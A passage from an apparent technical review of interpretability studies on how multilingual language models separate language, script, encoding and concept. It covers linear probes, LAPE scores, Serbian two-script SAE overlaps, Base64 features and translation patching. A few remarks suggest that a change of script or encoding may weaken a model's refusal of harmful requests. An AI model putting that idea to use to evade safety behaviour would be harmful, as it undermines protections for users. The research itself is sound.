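| 3 | 100% | 100% | 0.68 | −0.31 |
| 0.1 | 100% | 100% | −0.45 | 0.90 |

The points group by language when the gap is large and by content when it is small. The probe is perfectly accurate in both cases because it needs only the vertical coordinate.

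The nearest-mean test is also perfect in both cases, which matters for how to read Martins and Dunn. With the small gap, the English egg question is 0.500 from the English mean and 0.510 from the Chinese one. Its content takes it equally far from both means, so even a tiny difference in language decides which is nearer. The same holds for the cosine distance that Martins and Dunn used. Let m_S and m_P be the Spanish and Portuguese means scaled to length 1. A sentence with state x is nearer to the Spanish mean exactly when

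x · (m_S − m_P) > 0

This is a linear probe, meaning a weighted sum compared with a cut-off. Martins and Dunn's result of 98 to 99 percent is therefore strong evidence that language is readable in every layer of the model, but it does not show that language outweighs content. That would require checking whether a Spanish sentence is closer to unrelated Spanish sentences than to its own Portuguese translation. Martins and Dunn describe their measure this way at one point, but the figures they report are based on distances to means.

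A linear probe can identify language almost perfectly in a speech model even when the model's representations of different languages are thoroughly mixed. In *Language Discrimination Improves Linguistic Learning in Multilingual Speech Models*, de Seyssel, Chi and Aldeneh (2026) trained a model on equal amounts of spoken English and French. A linear probe misidentified the language of fewer than 1 percent of recordings, yet neighbouring representations were about as likely to come from different languages as from the same one. The same-language probability was 0.51, where 0.5 means complete mixing. They found much the same in three other multilingual speech models. The probe used whole recordings and the mixing measurement used short segments of sound, but repeating the measurement with whole recordings raised the probability only to 0.55. Text models may not behave the same way.

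Probe accuracy also has a ceiling that distance does not. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, *CLaS-Bench* (2026) found that linear probes exceeded 99 percent accuracy from layer 14 onward, but the vectors for different languages kept diverging and were furthest apart in layers 22 to 32. Probe accuracy alone would suggest that the representation of language changes little in the second half of the network.

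#### Averages and last tokens

Averaging over a sentence makes a weak signal easier to detect. Suppose the average token states of two languages differ by one standard deviation along some direction. The best cut-off then classifies 69 percent of single tokens correctly. If the variation is independent from token to token, averaging 25 tokens cuts the standard deviation by a factor of five and raises accuracy to 99 percent. Tokens in a sentence are not independent, so the gain would be smaller, but averaging will still tend to reveal more language information than reading a single token.

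This cannot be the whole explanation, because probes on single tokens often succeed too. In *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs*, Kim and Lee (2025) trained probes on the last token of sentences in English, Spanish, French, German and Chinese, using six models. Accuracy was close to chance (20 percent) before the first layer and between 93 and 99.8 percent after it, depending on the model. The first layer had moved enough information from the rest of the sentence to the last token to identify the language.

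Kim and Lee report an average accuracy of 99.8 percent across models, but their detailed results do not support that figure. Averaged over layers, accuracy for individual models ranges from 85.5 to 96.2 percent. GPT-OSS-20B, the largest of the six, had the lowest average, and its accuracy for Chinese was only 72 percent. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network raised accuracy for Chinese to 80 percent. Some of that model's language information therefore seems to take a form that a linear probe cannot capture. This could also explain the result in the middle of Sarvam-30B.

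#### Languages and models

Differences between the models are more likely than differences between the languages to explain why the probe did badly on Sarvam-30B. A probe's task is usually harder with more languages or more closely related ones. But the six languages probed in Sarvam-30B are written in six different scripts, whereas Spanish and Portuguese remained distinct in Llama 3.2 1B despite sharing a script and much of their vocabulary. Sarvam-30B has about thirty times as many parameters as Llama 3.2 1B, and its developers built it for Indian languages, which could have led it to represent them similarly. Like GPT-OSS-20B, it also sends each token through a few of its many specialised subnetworks.

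*Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026) gives some evidence that the mix of training languages matters. In a controlled translation task, English words competed more strongly with the correct answer in the middle layers of Llama-2-7B than in those of Aya-23-8B and Apertus-8B, which are more multilingual. The paper also compares two ways of identifying the language of a middle layer. One fits statistical clusters to the hidden states to find which language's states a given state resembles. The other generates short continuations from a middle layer and identifies their language, which indicates the words a state would produce. The two methods can disagree because a state inside the Hindi cluster could produce English words.

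None of these studies changed one factor at a time, so the size of each factor's effect is a guess. Running the same probe on the same translated sentences in Llama 3.2 1B and Sarvam-30B, once with averaged states and once with the last token, would help measure these effects. The two descriptions of the middle layers are still compatible, because content can account for more of the distance between states there than elsewhere in the network while language remains recoverable.

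### When languages are independent factors

If language is a set of directions, changing one language's direction might disturb the others. Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) examined this in *When Language Representations Interact*, using four Germanic languages (English, German, Dutch and Swedish) and four Romance languages (French, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese). For each of the 28 language pairs, they computed a direction in Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. They took words that are single tokens in both languages, subtracted each word's output vector from that of its translation, and averaged the differences.

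Ordinary angles between such directions can mislead, because the output vectors of a model vary much more along some axes than others. Marinov and colleagues therefore used the *causal inner product*, an adjusted way of multiplying two vectors:

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Σ⁻¹ v

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of all the output vectors in the vocabulary, and its inverse gives less weight to the axes along which they vary most. Suppose the variance is 4 on the first axis and 1 on the second. The directions (2, 1) and (2, −1) have an ordinary cosine similarity of 0.6, but their causal inner product is 4/4 − 1 = 0, so they are perpendicular once the large variance of the first axis is accounted for. The theory behind the method predicts that the directions of two concepts will be perpendicular in this sense if the concepts are independent, meaning that changing one leaves the other unaffected.

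Most pairs of directions with no language in common were close to perpendicular. Pairs with a common language would overlap even if each language had its own perpendicular vector of equal length. The English-to-French and English-to-Spanish directions would then have a cosine similarity of 0.5, because both subtract English. Overlaps between directions with no language in common are therefore more informative, and these tended to follow known relationships between languages. For example, French and Spanish Wikipedia texts separated to some extent along the Italian-to-Portuguese direction, but hardly at all along the German-to-English direction. Directions involving German also overlapped with one for capital letters, presumably because German capitalises every noun.

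The four languages of each family formed the corners of a shape like a tetrahedron, with more similar languages closer together. This shape was roughly perpendicular to a direction that represented the family. A model can therefore represent the family (Germanic) almost separately from the specific language (Dutch rather than Swedish).

Marinov and colleagues suggest that overlaps like these could predict side effects. For example, a safety filter developed in English might carry over partly to Spanish and less well to a more distant language. They did not test a filter, and their languages all use the Latin alphabet, so they could not compare related languages with truly distant ones. They also analyzed only the vectors from which the model chooses its next word, not the middle layers.

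The adjusted product needs more checking. Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway, as Marinov and colleagues acknowledge, so they rely on the pattern of the exceptions. Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, tested the method with a stricter control. They used it to carry concept directions from one language to another in 17 models and four language pairs, then repeated this with a fake covariance matrix that had the same variances along randomly chosen axes. The real matrix beat plain alignment in 50.3 percent of cases and the fake one in 51.0 percent. Any benefit for this task seems to come from damping large variances in general, whatever the axes mean. The overlaps between related languages could still be real, but a similar control with random axes would make them more convincing.

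### From reading to use

Martins and Dunn write that the model uses language-specific information, even in the middle layers. Their experiments change the input and measure the states but never change a state to see what happens to the output, so they show only that the information is available to the model.

When Gonen and colleagues deleted the language-identity subspace, mBERT ranked more foreign words highly. When Chang and colleagues moved XLM-R's states from one language's mean to another's, the model predicted words in the new language. These results are good evidence that the two models use language directions to choose the language of a word. The evidence for newer models is weaker. Marinov and colleagues added their directions to the states of three current models, and the odds of the target words shifted steadily in the expected direction, but they gained little control over the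 text the models then generated.

Choosing the language of a word is only one behaviour, and none of these studies measured refusal. The earlier example of a refusal rule had a language penalty of 0.6, but a model with a penalty of 0 could have the same hidden states up to the layer that applies the rule. Probes and distances computed from those states would then be the same for both models, although one answers the harmful Swahili request and the other refuses it.

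## Experiments that change script or encoding and keep the content

The English and Hindi versions of the egg question differ in vocabulary, grammar and script. A probe that separates their hidden states could be detecting any of these differences. To find out which one the residue reflects, researchers change one and keep the others fixed. They can write a Hindi sentence in Latin letters, shuffle its words without changing the script, or express one inference both as prose and as code.

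### The LAPE score

In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of changing script and word order separately in two Llama and two Gemma models. They examined neurons and SAE features in the feed-forward sublayers, which process each token separately. They identified language-associated units using Language Activation Probability Entropy (LAPE), a score that Tang and colleagues introduced in 2024.

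Let P_k be the share of tokens in language k on which a unit is active. Dividing by the sum over all n languages gives

p_k = P_k / (P_1 + … + P_n)

and the score is the entropy of these normalised shares:

LAPE = −Σ p_k ln p_k

If a neuron is active on 36 percent of Hindi tokens, 2 percent of English tokens and 2 percent of Russian tokens, its normalised shares are 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, and their entropy is 0.39 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A neuron equally active in all three languages would score ln 3, or 1.10. A low score means that a neuron is active mostly for one language or a few.

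Normalisation removes information about how often a unit is active. A neuron active on 0.36 percent of Hindi tokens and 0.02 percent of the others would also score 0.39. Verma and colleagues therefore discarded neurons that were not often active in any language, then kept the 1 percent with the lowest entropy. They required an SAE feature to be active in at least 98 percent of the examples in at least one language. A feature for eggs could not meet that threshold, so the SAE version of the method selects features that respond to a language regardless of topic.

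### Romanised and shuffled text

Verma and colleagues took the same sentences in eleven languages and used a standard program to romanise them (write them in Latin letters). They selected units once with every language in its native script, once with every language romanised, and once with the romanised text stripped of accents and other marks. For each language, they computed the Jaccard overlap between the selected sets.

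The overlap between native and romanised text was typically below 0.3, except for Spanish, which already uses Latin letters. In Llama-3.2-1B, native Hindi, romanised Hindi and romanised Hindi without accents gave three largely separate sets. The overlap for neurons rose to about 0.3 around layer 9 of 16 and then fell, while the overlap for SAE features stayed low in every layer. Low overlap in the first layers is unsurprising because the two scripts have different tokens. Verma and colleagues argue that tokenisation can't be the whole explanation, because the overlap is still low in the middle layers.

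Romanised text also shared almost no units with English, and they conclude that it occupies a region separate from both English and the native script. The selection method weakens this conclusion because it tends to exclude the units that romanised Hindi would share with English through the alphabet. For example, a unit that is equally active on all text in Latin letters is active only for English and Spanish in the native-script run. Its entropy is then ln 2, or 0.69, and it could qualify as language-associated. In the romanised run it is active for all eleven languages, so its entropy rises to ln 11, or 2.40, and it is excluded.

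Their own results contain a sign of this problem. They found a set of English neurons that qualified in the native-script run but not in the romanised one. Romanising changed the text in the other languages but left the English practically unchanged, so these neurons' activity on English can hardly have changed.

Shuffling the words had a much smaller effect. Overlap between ordinary and shuffled text was often above 0.7 for Korean, Chinese, Japanese, Thai and the languages in Cyrillic, but lower for the SAE features of several languages in Latin script. Chinese, Japanese and Thai do not put spaces between words, so their results depend on how the program split sentences into words. A program that split only at spaces would leave many sentences intact. The Korean and Russian results are better evidence because those languages use spaces.

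Verma and colleagues read the contrast as evidence that these units follow surface form and largely ignore syntax. The two changes also differ greatly in size, since romanisation replaces nearly every token and shuffling keeps most of them. LAPE counts how often a unit is active, regardless of token order, so it would still identify a unit that responded to particular common tokens after the text was shuffled, but not after it was romanised. The experiment is therefore clearer evidence that the units depend on written form than that they depend on script itself.

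#### Does the model understand romanised text?

A model might use different units for romanised Hindi because it cannot interpret the romanised text. To test this, Verma and colleagues had the models translate into English and scored the translations for similarity to references. Llama-3-8B scored 0.75 on Russian in Cyrillic and 0.67 on romanised Russian, so it could translate both. But its average overlap in units between scripts was only about 0.25, compared with about 0.60 for shuffled text. Gemma-2-9B gave similar results.

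The check works less well for other languages. When the text was romanised, Llama-3-8B's score fell from 0.72 to 0.42 on Hindi and from 0.67 to 0.14 on Japanese. The smaller Llama-3.2-1B, the model behind most of the detailed results, scored only 0.14 on romanised Hindi. Spelling may be part of the difficulty, since a program that converts letter by letter turns the name राम, which Hindi speakers usually type as "Ram", into "rāma".

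Average overlap was about 0.11 in Llama-3.2-1B, less than half that in Llama-3-8B, which also reads romanised text better. Poor comprehension could therefore explain some of the separation, but the results for Russian suggest that it does not explain all of it.

#### Units that survive a change of script

Verma and colleagues next tested whether the units reflect a language's family, syntax and sound system, as recorded in the lang2vec database. For each unit, they fitted a regression to predict a property from the unit's average activity in each language, then tested it on languages left out of the fit. Units that qualified in both native and romanised text predicted these properties best. Language family could be predicted from the early layers on, while sound systems became predictable mainly in the deepest layers.

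This makes sense if a unit that still responds to Hindi after romanisation is responding to something other than its letters. But with so few languages, a regression can score well by chance, and the reported figures average the best score for each group of properties. The ranking of the units is therefore more informative than the size of the scores.

To test whether the model uses these units, Verma and colleagues also intervened on neurons and measured *perplexity*, which expresses a model's uncertainty about text as a number of equally likely next tokens. In one test, they replaced each selected neuron's activity during English text with its average activity on Hindi text, and vice versa. The table gives perplexity afterwards as a multiple of its normal value.

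| Model and text | Neurons found in both scripts | Neurons found only in native script |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, English | 0.95 | 1.50 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Hindi | 1.05 | 0.31 |
| Llama-3-8B, English | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| Llama-3-8B, Hindi | 1.06 | 7.74 |
| Gemma-2-2B, English | 0.90 | 5.21 |
| Gemma-2-2B, Hindi | 2.23 | 0.68 |

The improvement to 0.31 is misleading because, with those neurons altered, Llama-3.2-1B often switched from Hindi to fluent English, which is more predictable for the model.

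In another test, setting to zero the neurons that qualified for both ordinary and shuffled text multiplied Hindi perplexity by 2.8 in Llama-3.2-1B and 4.3 in Llama-3-8B, while zeroing random neurons changed it by a few percent. Zeroing the qualifying neurons also made the models mix scripts within words. For example, the Hindi word for "tenants", किरायेदारों, became "किरायedarों". But the same intervention slightly lowered Llama-3-8B's perplexity on English.

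In the main text, Verma and colleagues conclude that the units unaffected by changes of surface form matter most for generating text. The zeroing results in Hindi are consistent with this for word order. For script, the Llama results suggest the opposite, because replacing the neurons found in both scripts had little effect and replacing those found only in the native script had a large one. The paper's appendix accordingly concludes that neurons tied to script matter most. The two conclusions are compatible only if word order and script are treated separately, since neurons unaffected by word order can still be closely tied to script.

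The size of these effects is also doubtful. The reported figures imply that the unmodified Llama-3.2-1B had a perplexity of about 2,350 on ordinary English sentences, where a value in the tens would be normal. In Gemma-2-2B, zeroing random neurons changed perplexity to between 0.15 and 3.15 times its usual value. The mixed-script words are more convincing, since they appeared in both model families and did not appear when random neurons were zeroed.

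### Serbian in two scripts

Serbian avoids the problem of unnatural romanisation because its speakers use Latin and Cyrillic letters interchangeably. Fixed rules convert one script into the other. For example, "Kako da skuvam jaje?" and "Како да скувам јаје?" are both normal ways to write "How do I cook an egg?" *One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, 2026) compares the SAE features that the same sentence activates in each script.

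The study covers five Gemma 3 models with between 270 million and 27 billion parameters, and the SAEs that Google DeepMind published for them as Gemma Scope 2. Karne wrote 30 sets of sentences, each with an original, a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence, in English and both Serbian scripts. For each sentence he recorded which of 65,536 features were active at the last token, in three or four layers per model. The average Jaccard overlaps were:

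| Sentences compared | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Same sentence, Latin and Cyrillic | 0.58 |
| Original and paraphrase, same script | 0.54 |
| Original and paraphrase, different scripts | 0.47 |
| Unrelated sentences, Latin and Cyrillic | 0.28 |
| Unrelated sentences, Serbian and English | 0.19 |

A model could have learned to pair the two spellings of a sentence if its training data contained both. The data is much less likely to have matched an original in Latin letters with a paraphrase in Cyrillic, so learned pairs are a less likely explanation for the 0.47 found for a paraphrase in the other script.

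Karne also concludes that changing the script alters the features less than rewording the sentence does. If two sets of active features are the same size and have Jaccard overlap J, they share a fraction 2J / (1 + J) of their features. By this measure, 73 percent of the active features remain after a change of script, 70 percent after a paraphrase, and 44 percent after a switch to an unrelated sentence. The first two figures are close, and the gap between them depends on how freely the paraphrases reword the originals. With 30 sentences, the comparison with unrelated text is much more reliable than the comparison with paraphrases.

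The advantage over unrelated text grew with model size. From the smallest model to the largest, overlap for the same sentence in two scripts rose from 0.50 to 0.65, while overlap for unrelated Serbian sentences in different scripts fell from about 0.42 to 0.21.

Reading only the last token may increase the measured overlap, because a sentence usually ends in a punctuation mark that is the same in both scripts. The unrelated sentences largely control for this, since they end in the same marks. Karne did not switch off any features, so his results do not show whether the model relies on the shared ones.

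### Do the two studies conflict?

Overlap was 0.58 in one study and typically below 0.3 in the other, and the two papers' conclusions are nearly opposite. The same model could produce both figures. Suppose a Serbian sentence activates 100 features in Latin script and 100 in Cyrillic, that 73 features appear in both sets, and that the other 27 in each set respond to the script. If we count all active features, as Karne did, the overlap is 73/127, or 0.57.

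Verma and colleagues counted only units associated with particular languages. Most of the 73 shared features would respond to content in many languages, so LAPE would discard them. If five respond to Serbian in either script and therefore qualify, each set has 32 members, the five plus 27 for the script, and the overlap is 5/59, or 0.08. The overlap is lower for the same sentence and model because LAPE has removed most of the features the two versions shared.

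I think this explanation resolves most of the apparent conflict, but exposure to the two scripts during training probably matters too. Serbian text is common in both scripts, while Hindi romanised with scholarly accent marks is rare. The studies also used different models, and Karne read one token per sentence, while Verma and colleagues counted activity over all tokens. Applying LAPE to the two Serbian scripts and counting all active features for native and romanised Hindi would show how much each difference contributes.

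For refusal, it matters whether a feature for harmful content is among the 73 that stay active when the script changes. If it is, any failure to refuse must arise elsewhere. Verma and colleagues suggest that a change of script may send a request through different internal subspaces and so weaken safety behaviour. Neither study measured how a model represents harm or whether it refuses.

### Where script becomes separable

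*The Latin Substrate* (Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues, 2026) studied Hindi and Arabic by comparing 900 pairs of sentences in native and Latin script in two Llama 3.1 models and two Aya Expanse models. The two versions of a sentence became less similar with depth, and the scripts separated most clearly in the later layers.

In Llama-3.1-8B, a linear probe could barely tell the scripts apart in the early layers. This is surprising because the two versions share almost no tokens, and the states in early layers stay close to the tokens. The way the probe was trained may explain the result, since probes succeeded at most layers in the Aya models. The similarity scores are therefore better evidence of a late separation than the probe results.

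Gurgurov and colleagues then looked for the components that determine the script of the answer by patching activations between the two versions of a sentence, one attention head at a time. In Llama-3.1-8B, five heads in the later layers accounted for most of the effect. Copying their native-script activity throughout generation made the model answer in Devanagari instead of Latin letters on all 70 test prompts. Copying it only at the first token worked on 36 percent of prompts, and copying the activity of five random heads had no effect. Heads found with Arabic also changed the script of answers in Russian, so they do not seem to be specific to one alphabet.

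Turning a Devanagari answer into Latin letters was harder and depended on many attention heads. When the researchers disabled the ten most important heads, the model switched from Devanagari to Latin letters on 20 percent of prompts and never from Latin to Devanagari. They take this as a sign that Latin script is the model's default.

These results fit a model that shares much of its processing between scripts and chooses the spelling late, but the separation is incomplete. In one example, Gurgurov and colleagues asked for a short story in Marathi and used the heads to switch the answer to Latin letters, but the story came out in Hindi. Marathi and Hindi both normally use Devanagari, so changing the script apparently affected the choice of language too.

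### Prose, code and mathematical notation

*Beyond Language* (Yuan and Su, 2026) tested how far shared representations extend to code and mathematical notation, which differ from prose by more than spelling. Its TriForm benchmark expresses 18 reasoning concepts, such as the rule "if P then Q; P; therefore Q", in six forms: English, Chinese and French prose, Python, mathematical notation and a list of steps. Each concept has three instances in each form, for a total of 324 texts. The five models tested, from GPT-2 XL to Llama-3.1-8B, had not been trained as assistants.

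Yuan and Su tested whether texts that share a concept or a form have final states that lie closer together. They correlated the distance between each pair of texts with whether the two differed in concept, and separately with whether they differed in form. Depending on the model, the highest correlation in any layer was 0.10 to 0.20 for concept and 0.43 to 0.53 for form. Form predicted distance better, but a probe trained to name the concept in one form and tested on another was still right 33 to 60 percent of the time, compared with 5.6 percent for guessing.

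To isolate the concepts, they averaged the states for each concept over all six forms, which cancels much of the variation due to form. The states had 1,600 to 4,096 dimensions, depending on the model, and they kept only the ten directions along which the 18 averages varied most. Within this subspace, the correlation with concept rose to between 0.32 and 0.37, and the correlation with form fell to 0.12 or less. Some of the gain comes from using the concept labels to choose the directions. But when the directions were fitted to half of the concepts, a probe still identified the other half with 29 to 36 percent accuracy in three models, compared with at most 11 percent by guessing.

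Yuan and Su tested the subspace by intervention as well. Let h_s and h_t be states for the same concept in two forms, and let P be the projection onto the ten directions. They replaced h_t with

h_t + P(h_s − h_t)

which imports only the concept part of the other state. On average, 90 to 96 percent of the model's ten most likely next tokens stayed the same. When they imported the ten directions of greatest overall variation instead, the figure was 60 to 74 percent, and with the whole state it was 44 to 56 percent.

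The concept part is therefore compatible between forms, but this result is weaker than it may seem. Both texts express the same concept, so a successful transfer looks much like a transfer of nothing important. Transferring ten random directions left about 99 percent of the top tokens unchanged, because they carried so little information. Transferring a different concept would be a better test, because the output should then change to match it.

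Yuan and Su also found a large gap between code and mathematics. When they transferred the whole state from English prose, 65 to 73 percent of the top tokens survived in mathematical notation, but only 16 to 22 percent did in Python. They attribute the gap to the difference between describing an inference and giving instructions for carrying it out.

Their example texts suggest a simpler explanation. The English text states that rain makes the ground wet, that it is raining, and that the ground is therefore wet. The Python text defines a function that returns q if p is true. It doesn't mention rain, assert p or reach a conclusion, although the function is named "modus_ponens" after the rule. The texts also end differently, which matters because the measurement depends on the next token, and what follows a Python function is unlike what follows a sentence or a formula. The gap may partly reflect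 the missing content and different endings, so it is weak evidence about how well the model relates code to prose.

### Base64 and other encodings

Encoded text can be harder to relate to ordinary text than text in another script. Romanisation usually turns a given letter into the same Latin letters wherever it occurs. Base64 converts each group of three plain English characters into four new ones, so a word's encoding depends on where the word starts. For example, "an egg" becomes "YW4gZWdn", in which "ZWdn" stands for "egg", but "1 egg" becomes "MSBlZ2c=", which does not contain "ZWdn". A model therefore cannot learn a single Base64 spelling of "egg" as it can learn the Cyrillic spelling of a Serbian word.

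Models have internal features for encodings and scripts. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), an early demonstration of sparse autoencoders, describes one feature for Base64 and another for Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13 percent of the model's training tokens but 81 percent of the tokens on which the Arabic feature was active. Turning up the Base64 feature made the model write Base64, and turning up the Arabic feature made it write Arabic.

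With a larger dictionary, the Base64 feature split into three. One of the three was strongly active on "ICAg", the Base64 for three spaces. When the researchers decoded the other examples on which it was active, every one was readable text, usually computer code. The model was therefore distinguishing between kinds of encoded material, though it could have done so from common fragments such as "ICAg" without decoding the text.

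There is much less evidence on encodings than on scripts. The 2023 features come from a one-layer model, which is too small to show whether Base64 text reaches the shared middle-layer states described earlier. The 2026 studies of script did not include encoded text, and the code in TriForm is a programming language rather than an encoding of the English sentences. A Base64 version of the Serbian experiment would be easy to build, since any sentence can be encoded without loss. It would also need to test whether the model can decode each sentence, because low overlap could otherwise mean only that decoding had failed.

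## Patching experiments that separate the concept from the output language

The studies of script mostly compared hidden states without altering them, whereas activation patching tests which information the model uses. Word translation suits this method because a prompt can supply the concept, the output language, or both.

### One patch, step by step

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, gave models pairs of translation prompts. The source prompt asks for the Italian translation of the German word "Buch" (book). It starts with five solved examples of the form Deutsch: "Dorf" - Italiano: "villaggio", and its last line stops just after the quotation mark that opens the answer. The target prompt has the same layout but asks for the Chinese translation of the French word "citron" (lemon). A patch at layer j then takes three steps:

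1. Run the source prompt and save the hidden state of its last token, the opening quotation mark, after layer j.
2. Run the target prompt as far as layer j and overwrite the state of its last token with the saved one.
3. Run the remaining layers and read the probabilities for the next token.

In symbols, the second step is

h_T(n, j) ← h_S(m, j)

where m and n are the last positions in the source prompt S and the target prompt T. All other tokens of the target prompt keep their own states, so later layers can still collect information from them.

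The answer can be either concept in either language. To find the probability of a concept in a language, Dumas and colleagues added up the probabilities of the first tokens of all its translations in BabelNet, a multilingual dictionary. The French translations of "shop", for example, include "commerce", "magasin" and "boutique". The researchers left out pairs of concepts whose translations begin with the same token.

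### Language first, then concept

The paper numbers the layers of Llama 2 7B from 0 to 31. Over 200 pairs of prompts, the likeliest answer changed with the depth of the patch:

| Patched layer | Likeliest answer | Concept | Output language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | 柠檬 | lemon (target prompt) | Chinese (target prompt) |
| 12–16 | limone | lemon (target prompt) | Italian (source prompt) |
| 17–31 | libro | book (source prompt) | Italian (source prompt) |

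A patch at layer 14 changes the output language but not the concept. By that depth, the state of the quotation mark already determines that the answer will be in Italian, but later layers still retrieve the concept "lemon" from the French word. A patch at layer 20 changes both, because the model has already retrieved the concept by then.

Patches before layer 12 made no difference, even when the source prompt paired random words in random languages. Dumas and colleagues conclude that the state in these layers contains only a marker that an answer comes next, and nothing specific to the translation task. A more cautious conclusion is that the answer does not depend on any language information the state may contain. Kim and Lee's probes could identify the language of a sentence from its last token after a single layer, and patching cannot detect information that later layers ignore or replace.

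The order was less distinct in newer models. In Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 7B, the probability of the old concept in the new language rose less in the middle layers. These models probably compute the language and the concept in overlapping layers.

None of these patches produced 书, the new concept in the old language. To get it, the researchers patched the last token of the word to be translated instead of the final quotation mark, replacing the state for "citron" with the state for "Buch". They patched layer j and every layer after it, because the concept is transferred to the quotation mark over several layers. Llama 2 gave a high probability to 书 when the patch began at layer 15 or earlier. When it began later, "lemon" had already been transferred to the quotation mark. Patching can therefore change the output language and the concept independently.

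### Averaging a concept over several languages

Two explanations fit these results. The model might represent "book" the same way in every language, and then use one procedure to write it in Chinese and another to write it in Italian. Or it might represent "book" differently in German and Spanish, with a separate procedure for each pair of languages, such as German to Chinese. Averaging the states for "book" over several languages helps distinguish between the two explanations.

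Suppose a state is the sum of a concept part and a language part. "Book" is at (1, 2) in German and (1, −2) in Spanish, and "lemon" is at (−1, 2) and (−1, −2). Averaging each concept across the two languages gives (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the language parts cancel and the concepts remain distinct. Now suppose concepts are arranged differently in each language. "Book" is at (1, 1) in German and (−1, −1) in Spanish, and "lemon" is at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). A procedure made for one language can still distinguish the two concepts, but both averages are (0, 0).

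Dumas and colleagues averaged the states for a concept over five source prompts, with German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian as input languages and Italian, Finnish, Spanish, Russian and Korean as output languages. When they inserted the average into a French-to-Chinese prompt, the probability of the right Chinese word was higher than with a patch from one language pair. Averaging over five sets of example words in the same language pair did not raise it, so the improvement came from combining languages. They found the same result in five other models, including Llama 2 70B and the multilingual Aya 23 8B.

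This is good evidence for a shared concept representation, though one of the five source prompts in the main experiment had a Chinese input word, so a fifth of the average came from a word the model could have copied into its answer. Their last experiment avoids this problem. They took averages from source prompts that used no English and inserted them into a prompt for an English definition. A separate model that measures similarity in meaning rated the resulting definitions at least as close to the dictionary's as those Llama 2 wrote when prompted with the word itself.

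Averaging also doesn't necessarily destroy language-specific representations of a concept. If "book" had its own direction in each of five languages, the average would contain each direction at a fifth of its strength. A later layer that responded to all five could add them up and recover the concept. The five directions would then have the same effect in the model without having been merged into one.

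### A larger test with 398 nouns

In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) repeated the averaging experiment with 398 nouns at 26 points in the training of EuroLLM-1.7B, a small model for mainly European languages. They left English and both languages of the target prompt out of the average, so the model could not copy the answer from a source word in the same language. When the answer was in Mandarin Chinese, though, the average still included Cantonese, which shares many written words with it. They also counted an answer as correct only if the whole word matched, since "organ" and "organizer" can begin with the same token.

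For most language pairs, the patched model produced the right word at least as often as it did when translating the word normally. This was already true early in training. The gains were largest for answers in English, smaller for Chinese and smallest for Russian, so the benefit of a shared concept depends on how well the model can express it in the output language.

Native speakers examined the answers and found that part of the improvement came from the model choosing the expected meaning of ambiguous words and not copying the source word. The French word "avocat" can mean a lawyer or an avocado, and patching changed EuroLLM's translation from "avocado" to the expected answer, "attorney". Most languages have different words for the two, so an average over translations of "attorney" contains little of the avocado meaning. Patching also led the model to translate the French "tour" as "tower"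 instead of copying it into English. The average therefore preserves the concept, but a higher score does not mean that the model has become better at translating. For the rarest French and Spanish words, patching made translations into English worse.

Körner and colleagues also took the source and target prompts from the same language pair, which should have been the easiest case. Accuracy was no better than in normal translation, and often lower for languages with less training data. They infer that the patch does not fully overwrite the original word. This could happen if the word has several tokens, because the patch replaces only the last one.

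*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) uses the same kind of translation prompts but patches only the attention heads that copy concepts. According to Körner and colleagues, the results show that these heads work the same way across languages. Languages may therefore share the components that move a concept through the model as well as the states that represent it.

### Recalling facts

A study of factual recall seems to contradict the order found in translation. In *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) patched the last token of English statements into statements in other languages. They used XGLM and EuroLLM-9B, which predict the next word, and mT5, which has separate networks for processing the input and generating the output.

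One test copied a state from the English prompt "France's capital is" into the Spanish prompt "El idioma oficial de Francia es" ("The official language of France is"). In the middle layers, patches of this kind often made XGLM and EuroLLM complete the English prompt in the other prompt's language, here with "París". The patch had moved the relation (capital of) but not the language. Another test copied a state from the same English prompt into "La capital de Alemania es" ("The capital of Germany is"). Patches at somewhat later layers often produced the English "Berlin" instead of the Spanish "Berlín", so the state at those layers also determined the output language, although the model still took the country from the Spanish prompt.

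The results for factual recall and translation both fit the same order, at least in models that predict the next word. The model identifies the task first, then the language, then the answer. Fierro and colleagues conclude that the relation comes before the language in factual recall, and both teams describe this as the opposite of the order in translation. But the relation corresponds to the instruction "translate", and Dumas and colleagues used that instruction in both prompts of every pair, so their experiment could not show when the model identifies the task. In their experiment, the word to be translated came after the language, as the answer does in factual recall.

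In mT5, the relation and the language reached the last token at about the same layers, and patches rarely moved one without the other. Fierro and colleagues leave open whether mT5 combines the two or processes them separately at the same time.

### Translating whole sentences

In *Translation Heads* (2026), Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues extended patching from single words to sentences. They studied translation between English and ten other languages, including Swahili and Wolof, and looked for the attention heads responsible for the output language and those responsible for the meaning.

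The experiment used prompts containing five correct translations, along with two corrupted versions of those prompts. In one version, the example translations were correct but in a mixture of languages, so the prompt no longer indicated which language to use. In the other, the examples were in the right language but had unrelated meanings. Inserting each head's average activity on intact prompts into a corrupted prompt showed how much the probability of the correct next token recovered. Because a sentence has many tokens, the patch was applied at the position where the intact and corrupted prompts produced the most different predictions.

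Only five to ten heads had a large effect, and they were mostly the same heads for every pair of languages. In Gemma-3-12B, the top 5 percent of heads for language and the top 5 percent for meaning had a Jaccard overlap of 0.13. Lasnier and colleagues fairly call the two sets mostly disjoint, but each set shares 23 percent of its heads with the other, compared with about 5 percent for two random sets of that size. Some heads probably help the model learn from examples in general.

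Disabling the language heads stopped the models from translating into the right language. Vectors computed from the meaning heads in one translation direction also worked in others with little loss of quality. This suggests that the separation between meaning and output language extends beyond single words. It may be weaker in other tasks, because translation explicitly requires expressing the same meaning in another language.

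### The opposite of "small" in Claude 3.5 Haiku

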